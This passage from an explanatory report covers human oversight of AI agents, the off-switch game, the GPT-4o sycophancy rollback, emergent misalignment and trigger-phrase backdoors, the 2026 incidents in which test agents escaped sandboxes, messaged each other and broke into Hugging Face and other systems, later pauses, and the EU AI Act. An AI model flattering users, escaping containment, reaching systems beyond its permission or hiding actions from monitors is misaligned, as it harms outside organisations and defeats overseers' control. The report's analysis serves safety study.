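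*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, criticizes most controlled research for relying on artificial checking tasks, and that criticism applies to this experiment too. Professional engineers know their own software and have colleagues who also check it, so they might do better than the participants. On the other hand, two thirds of the agent's solutions in this experiment were faulty. A good agent fails much less often, and if one correct result is enough to make a supervisor less vigilant, a month of correct results could have a much larger effect. Applying the findings to frontier AI would require measuring how well experienced staff detect faults over weeks, with faults as rare as they are in practice.

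### What makes control meaningful?

A person's presence may not be enough to make control of an AI system more than a formality. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles from 2017, on human control, is that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked researchers what this would mean. The psychologist Joshua Greene gave the example of a walking robot whose operator has decided to let it choose where each foot lands. He found open-ended tasks harder, because someone who tells a human assistant to solve a problem doesn't add that the assistant mustn't break the law or spend all the company's money.

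In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

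A car's airbag can meet both conditions although nobody supervises it. It inflates for the reason its engineers intended, and they can answer for it. An AI system that decides welfare claims may meet neither, even if a clerk approves its decisions. The system may ignore a fact that everyone involved would consider decisive, such as a claimant's disability, and the clerk may have no idea how it works. Tracking is difficult for general-purpose AI, as Greene's assistant shows, because the relevant reasons include many that nobody thought to state.

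The conditions don't specify how much responsiveness or understanding is enough. An organisation that relies on supervisors can turn the conditions into five practical requirements and test each one.

| Requirement | What the supervisor needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to stop the system without asking a manager, and no penalty for an honest false alarm | Look at what happened to the last people who stopped it |
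| Time | A delay before the action takes effect that is longer than a proper check | Time some proper checks |
| Information | Evidence that doesn't come only from the agent's own account | Compare the agent's log with what it did |
| Competence | Enough skill to judge the work, kept up by practice | Give supervisors old cases whose answers are known |
| A tested means of stopping | A switch that also halts whatever the agent has started | Hold regular drills |

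The drills and old cases should be separate from live work. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

### How many supervisors?

Time is the hardest of these requirements to meet when a company uses many agents. If it runs 30,000 agents at once and assigns 20 to each supervisor, it needs 1,500 supervisors on duty at any moment. Covering all 168 hours of the week with people who each work 40 hours takes 4.2 times as many, or 6,300.

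Even then, each agent gets only three minutes of attention an hour. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task. If every agent finished one such task an hour, giving each agent 10.8 minutes of attention would require 5,400 people at a time (30,000 × 10.8/60).

The company could instead have software pick out suspicious actions. Suppose each agent takes 100 actions an hour, for a total of three million, and the software flags one in 1,000. If each flag takes five minutes to check, 250 people can check all 3,000 flags each hour. Suppose also that one action in a million is harmful and the software flags every harmful one. Only three of the 3,000 flags each hour are then real cases, and each supervisor sees one about every 83 hours, or once in two working weeks. Bainbridge thought people couldn't do this kind of watching.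 Supervisors also don't see any harmful action that the software misses.

Reducing what needs supervision is more promising. A company can prevent agents from making payments or deleting records, or require approval for those actions alone. If each agent asked for approval once a day, the 30,000 agents would send 1,250 requests an hour, and about 104 people could spend five minutes on each.

### When does it pay to defer to a person?

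*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have good reason to let a fallible person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off, and switching it off has a value of 0.

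Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. If the AI acts without asking a human, the expected value is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = 4. A reliable human would allow the good action and veto the bad one, so deferring is worth (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8. The extra 4 comes from the human's information, much as the value of a trial came from what the company learned.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

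0.8 × (1 − r) × 10 − 0.2 × r × 20 = 8 − 12r

which is more than 4 as long as r is below one third. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the more reliable the human has to be.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to a reliable human | Deferring pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
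| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

People seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. Let f be the chance that the supervisor blocks a good action and m the chance that she lets a bad one through. In the original example, deferring is worth 8 − 8f − 4m, which is more than the 4 the system achieves without her if 2f + m is less than 1. The programmers in the experiment missed about 61% of hidden defects. A supervisor who missed the same share of bad actions but never blocked a good one would raise the value from 4 to about 5.6, which is worthwhile if her time costs less than the difference. If she blocked more than about 20% of good actions, the system would do better without her. Supervision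 can therefore be worthwhile even if the supervisor misses most bad actions, but it is then a weak safeguard if a missed error could be catastrophic.

A company can use this arithmetic to decide when to require approval, whatever the machine's goals are. But the model's account of whether the machine will accept a veto depends on strong assumptions about those goals. The machine's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is, so it treats the human's decision as evidence. If it were certain what the human wanted, it would have reason to defer only to someone who never made mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also conclude that a machine must be uncertain about what the human wants if it is not to disable its off switch.

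The robot's estimate of its uncertainty must also be accurate. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being good, but the robot believes the chance is 99%, and the human errs 10% of the time. Given its belief, the robot would defer only to a human who erred less than 2% of the time, so it acts alone. Its average payoff is then 4, whereas deferring would have given it 6.8.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original game to any pattern of belief and human error, and criticises the original's bell-shaped beliefs and particular form of error as typically unrealistic. But it still assumes that the machine aims to serve people, and developers can't yet guarantee that training will produce such a machine. A model that has learned to pursue something else doesn't have the same reason to wait for approval, however competent its supervisor is.

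## What have AI developers done when their own experiments went wrong?

If supervisors can't rely on a model to wait for approval, its developer has to notice the problem and stop the work. Since 2025, developers and researchers have reported unexpected effects from an update, a small amount of extra training and a series of tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted parts of their work several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of how well developers can control what they build.

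### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and expected the change to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from telling people what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

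Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Those results were a poor check for sycophancy because user approval was both part of the training and a measure of success, so a model that pleased people too much would do well on both.

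OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could restore the old version for everyone, but it could not undo what people had done on the new version's advice. OpenAI admitted that it had not made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus.

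OpenAI then promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unreliable personality, even if the only evidence was its testers' impressions. This lowers the standard of proof for holding a model back. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In these roughly 6,000 examples, an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. The resulting model wrote unsafe code, as one would expect, but it also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes argued that AI should enslave people. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were of this kind, while the original model gave no such answers.

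When the users in the examples asked for flawed code to teach a security class, the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The apparent intention to deceive seems to have mattered. Betley and colleagues found the harmful answers only because they asked about things unrelated to programming. They also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, and a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed it as safe.

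Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice and in much smaller models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the harm as broad but much more apparent on some questions than on others. They varied the training schedule but found no strong example of a model learning the narrow task equally well without the wider damage. They also found that a model's internal activity when it read a test question, measured before the fine-tuning, helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. A developer could use this measurement as a warning, but only for questions it had thought to test.

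The damage is easy to repair in the laboratory, where researchers still have the original model. A team at OpenAI also found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour. But a few thousand examples on one subject had changed how the model behaved on many others. This is more troubling for van de Poel's advice to proceed in small steps, because people who take small steps usually assume that a small change will have a small effect.

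### Agents that reached real systems

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from what should have been a sealed test environment. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scored.

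The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed it first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, to connect it with its own test and conclude that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly explains the delay. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools.

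Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, in cases dating back to April. The testers had given the models internet access by mistake, so the models had not escaped from anything, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains. OpenAI then searched its records and found more cases. Over the summer, its agents had gathered information from American government websites in ways nobody had asked for, and in one case had reposted it elsewhere. The agencies said the agents had obtained only information that was already public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after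 security overhaul* (2026) reported.

The developers could end the tests, and the organisations could close the gaps in their defences, but nobody could undo the intrusions. The organisations had also not agreed to take part in the tests. OpenAI's first repairs were incomplete. On 20 September, two months after the company started rebuilding its defences, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet.

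### How safety frameworks are meant to work

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, a board committee oversees their decisions, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

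On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, would be Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The pause was precautionary because OpenAI restricted the work before it had established the danger.

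On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Two days later it began releasing the model in stages. The Critical label therefore allows release but requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether they are strong enough.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden hacking help that were designed to get round the model's safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software looks for misuse that the model itself doesn't refuse. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the July incident to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

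The improvement is large, but a perfect score in a limited number of tests is weak evidence about rare events. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, a model that attacked 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.97^100). At that rate, about 36 of 1,200 agents given similar tasks would attack. A model might also behave better in a test because it recognises it as one.

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports. *Dona do Claude adia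 treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, notes that the roadmap covers theft, sabotage, dangerous uses and the model's own behaviour, and that its goals can be revised.

A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may only give the lead to a careless one. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, so the remaining expectation of a pause will seldom apply. OpenAI's framework has a firmer trigger for pausing, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves the company wide discretion over when to resume.

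### What OpenAI and Anthropic halted in 2026

Some of these halts overlapped, and their causes ranged from a break-in to a company's decision to raise its standards. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of data.

| Company and date | What it stopped | Trigger | Duration | Condition for resuming |
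|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed | Over by 20 July, with limited access restored | New tests and safeguards |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Different for each kind of work | A separate safety check for each kind of work |
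| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | It could not rule out the Critical level | Different for each kind of work; much was still paused on 18 August | Meeting the new standard |
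| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | Longer than the two-week pause | Better evidence of safe behaviour from smaller runs |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Security concerns after the test intrusions | Several weeks | Stricter rules for tests |
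| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | No October release; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety criteria |
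| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of its own; no incident | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

OpenAI's September pause ended on 1 October, though the company did not announce this until 23 October. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times dated the decision to pause to 25 September, hours after OpenAI had disclosed what its agents did on government websites. Later reports, including *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site ITHome, say that the 20 September incident triggered a pause of 11 days. These dates fit a pause that began on 20 September and became public five days later.

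During its pause in frontier model training, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its own research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sealed environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. It said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could trivially use while hiding from the monitoring software, which is a narrower assurance than saying there was no route.

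Good behaviour in one version of an AI model does not guarantee good behaviour in the next. In September, OpenAI described the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra as its most aligned model to date. Weeks later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Astra had failed internal tests of alignment, which measured whether it stays within limits. OpenAI postponed the release to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

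### How well does stopping work?

OpenAI has shown that it can stop its most important work within days of an incident, and it has improved its means of doing so. ITHome reports that since the autumn OpenAI has had a control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But someone has to give that order. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and must otherwise pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection before anyone ordered a stop, and much longer if the system failed to detect the activity.

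In July, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, much like Wiener's patient without sensation. The expanded monitoring addresses this directly and uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

Most of the halts came after an incident or another failure. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra are better examples of precaution, because test results prompted them. Anthropic's delay in November had even less to do with an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement, which says that the company undertook the delay "proactively". The written rules were a poor guide to what either company would do. About nine months after dropping its pledge to delay training, Anthropic delayed it anyway, while OpenAI released a Critical model under a framework with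 strict-sounding thresholds.

OpenAI answers its critics by arguing that its halts show its safety process is working. It made this argument about a model built for long tasks, whose failures it described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In a statement quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, the company said that tests before deployment are essential but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss". It had given a few employees access, paused when problems emerged, built better tests and then restored limited access.

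The reply is convincing for that model, because the procedure was much like the one van de Poel recommends and the problems appeared while access was limited. It is also somewhat convincing for GPT-4o, although by then the experiment included hundreds of millions of people. It does not excuse the Hugging Face attack, which harmed outsiders who had to discover it for themselves. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which raises the question of why the test went ahead without equivalent ones.

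### Stopping while rivals continue

The companies were also competing for customers and investors when they decided on these halts. OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that investors were then complaining about OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen 18% in a quarter, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. OpenAI began releasing Astra sixteen days after announcing the pause.

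Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's newsletter, argues that Anthropic's delay affected a model nobody outside the company could see, while new products came out as usual in September and November. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in October as a risk to investors, in the documents for its stock market listing, and Amodei then presented it to the public in November as evidence of caution. The newsletter concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in such documents can bring legal penalties.

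There is still evidence that the halts were serious. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller experiments continued, however, so the delay to the next model will probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks.

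The length of a pause is a poor measure of its value. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that developers need enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay can guarantee this. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that the result would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour internally. A company under pressure can work hard on security for two weeks and still resume too early.

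Halting a release also leaves the model in use inside the company. According to Exame, staff at both companies said in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a system inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk. Employees may give such a model access to internal messages, software and the wider internet, so the experiment continues with fewer people watching.

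### What can outsiders check?

Independent evaluators have seen more of these companies than the public has. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, both published reports on the Hugging Face attack. In October they published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal defences. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the repairs.

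The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly test the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains. In both cases outsiders could find faults, but the public had to take the company's word that it had fixed them. The US government's review of new models is voluntary, and the government had not published the details when Axios wrote about it in August.

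It should be easier to check whether a company has paused than whether its model is safe. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and an auditor with access to the computing records could confirm when it stopped and restarted. The auditor could also compare the start date with an earlier plan, if the company had filed one with an independent party. It would be harder to judge whether the developer had good reason to resume. Outsiders would have to repeat the tests on the repaired system before work restarted, and the developer would have to accept that they might find it unready.

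## How far does AI law require precaution?

An outside auditor can check a developer's repairs only if the developer cooperates or the law requires it to. A law can also settle in advance questions that developers would otherwise decide for themselves, such as how dangerous a model must be before its release needs permission. We can judge how much precaution a law requires by asking what threat triggers it, who must supply the evidence, who can stop the activity, and when someone must review the decision.

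The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets unusually detailed rules. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes strict duties on uses it classes as high-risk, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most of the rest alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic build.

### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). Amendments postponing many of the duties took effect six days earlier. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the EU had published them only on 24 July.

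| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines by the Commission possible a year later | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
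| Marking AI-made content so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Since August 2026, authorities have been able to enforce the original bans, the duties for general-purpose models and most of the disclosure rules. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the extra time for marking content does not extend to the other disclosure duties. The duties for high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act's precautions, do not apply yet.

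The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the amendments, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to lateness among many of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. This is a reasonable justification, because a company that doesn't know how to comply may produce paperwork instead of safety. But people who apply for jobs or loans in the meantime go without the protection.

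A less visible provision may matter more. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can keep selling that model indefinitely without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 would qualify. Its maker would then have a reason not to fix a deep flaw, because a major redesign would bring in all the duties at once. The law creates this kind of lock-in for all high-risk systems except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case.

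### Bans and high-risk duties

The original bans cover practices such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Lawmakers banned these uses because they considered them unacceptable, and a company cannot avoid a ban by showing that its product works well.

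The European Parliament and Council cite the spread of "nudification" apps, which had already produced victims before the new bans. The scope of the bans is more precautionary than their timing. They cover systems made for nudification and any system without reasonable safeguards that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, so a provider can break the law before anyone has complained.

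Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, as far as is reasonable given how they distributed the system. Lawmakers mention open-source release as one example of a circumstance to consider. The law may therefore require the least of providers that publish their models' weights, although their mistakes are the hardest to undo. Under a precautionary rule, being unable to recall a model would be a reason for better safeguards before release.

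For a high-risk system, the burden of proof falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before selling it, the provider must assess the known and reasonably foreseeable dangers, check the quality of its data, keep technical records, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider has the evidence, and in most of the listed uses, including hiring and education, it also decides for itself whether the system complies, so nobody independent has to examine that evidence before the sale. Outside assessors mainly review certain biometric systems and products that already need an independent check.

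Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar means. Organisations that use the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover much of what a supervisor needs, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for checking or require evidence that supervisors catch the system's mistakes. Experiments show that they often miss them.

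The 2026 amendments also relaxed a related duty on training. Companies originally had to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, a duty that is easier to meet and harder to enforce.

### Trials under supervision

Two procedures in the Act resemble the contained trial. Article 57 requires every member state to take part in at least one "regulatory sandbox", a controlled environment where companies develop and test AI for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Officials can suspend the testing if they find a significant danger that can't be reduced. A company that follows the plan and the officials' guidance in good faith won't face fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage.

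The sandbox also limits what the company may do with personal data. Processing such data must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) singles out as particularly challenging. For instance, a bank could test on real records whether a model predicts unpaid loans, but could not use the trial to refuse anyone a loan.

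Article 60 allows trials of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, under stricter conditions.

- **Approval.** The company submits a plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires express permission, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains.
- **Duration.** A trial can last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first and explains why.
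- **Consent.** Under Article 61, participants must agree freely beforehand, after learning about the trial's aims and any inconvenience to them (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*). The company must also tell them how long the trial should last. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- **Reversibility.** People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
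- **Incidents.** After a serious incident, the company must report it and then either reduce the danger at once or suspend the trial until it has done so. If it can't, it must end the trial.

These conditions come closer to van de Poel's than anything else in the Act, but they have two gaps. First, a trial is approved if the authority does not respond, which moves the burden back to the authority, since an understaffed office can approve a plan without reading it. Second, police forces can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, although the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

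In 2026 lawmakers extended Article 60 from the listed uses to products such as medical devices, and added Article 60a for cars, aircraft, ships and machinery. Each country can decide whether to allow trials of these, under a plan that the company and the authority agree on. Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent and the time limit, but leaves out the requirement that decisions be reversible. This is probably for the practical reason that nobody can reverse a car's decision not to brake. The requirement is therefore missing where mistakes are most likely to be permanent. National rules must still ensure a high level of protection, and their quality will depend on how strictly each country interprets that standard.

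These rules do not cover the experiments that went wrong in 2026. The Act largely excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, apart from trials in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment, so a similar test in Europe would probably need no approval under these articles.

### Monitoring and the power to intervene

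Once a high-risk system is on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its performance under a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Both articles can have little effect before December 2027, when the rules that define a high-risk system begin to apply, although the amendments did not postpone the articles by name.

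The amendments gave the Commission's AI Office more power. It now supervises most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter offices in the EU, copy records, demand access to a system and order a company to preserve data. They can also restrict a system or have it withdrawn, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. With these powers, officials could check a company's repairs themselves.

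Slow enforcement is a problem, however. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a company, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By some estimates, the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete doubles in about that time. The Office can act sooner on its own initiative, but only if it has enough experts, and lawmakers left its budget to later negotiations.

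### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models depend partly on how much computation is used to train them. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence.

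All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also test it (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can examine the model, require changes and restrict or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

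This is the most precautionary part of the Act. A threshold based on computing power applies before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous, which suits a technology whose abilities often surprise its developers. But developers don't need permission to release a model, and the Commission's power to intervene afterwards is little help once the weights are public.

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden object that the Act doesn't directly address human extinction or the danger that an AI system might escape human control. They are right about extinction but go too far about control, because the Act's preamble lists control problems and models that copy themselves among the systemic risks that developers should consider.

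### Is a "risk-based" law precautionary?

The EU calls the AI Act risk-based, and people disagree about whether that makes it precautionary. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from AEI, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that it does. The precautionary principle has been part of the EU's treaties since 1992, and AEI traces the Act's risk management to it. This approach is modelled on the approval of new medicines, where the developer must test the product, prove that it is acceptably safe and keep monitoring it after release. AEI thinks the approach suits older AI systems better than large language models, and recommends rules for specific applications instead.

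AEI's account makes the Act sound stricter than it is. Most providers of high-risk AI assess their own systems, whereas a drug company needs official approval. AEI also counts a directive on AI liability as part of the law, but it was only a proposal, which the Commission later withdrew. The Act's list of high-risk uses already largely follows AEI's recommendation, since it regulates specific applications such as hiring.

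Lawmakers' choice of targets is evidence against reading the EU's AI Act as precautionary. In its 2021 proposal, which Druzin and colleagues quote, the Commission said it was targeting AI systems whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". The Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That definition suits dangers that people can estimate, but the precautionary principle is meant for dangers too uncertain to estimate.

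The two sides are mostly looking at different parts of the law. The law is precautionary in its burden of proof, monitoring and powers to intervene, but mostly not in its choice of high-risk uses, because there was already evidence of discrimination in hiring and errors in policing. The systemic-risk rules are precautionary in both what they regulate and how they regulate it, except that nobody has to approve a release.

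### A duty to consider a moratorium

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 13 calls on states to enable controlled environments where developers can experiment with AI under official supervision. One reason, according to the explanatory report, is that some developers can't proceed with an innovation unless they can be reasonably sure that it won't do harm.

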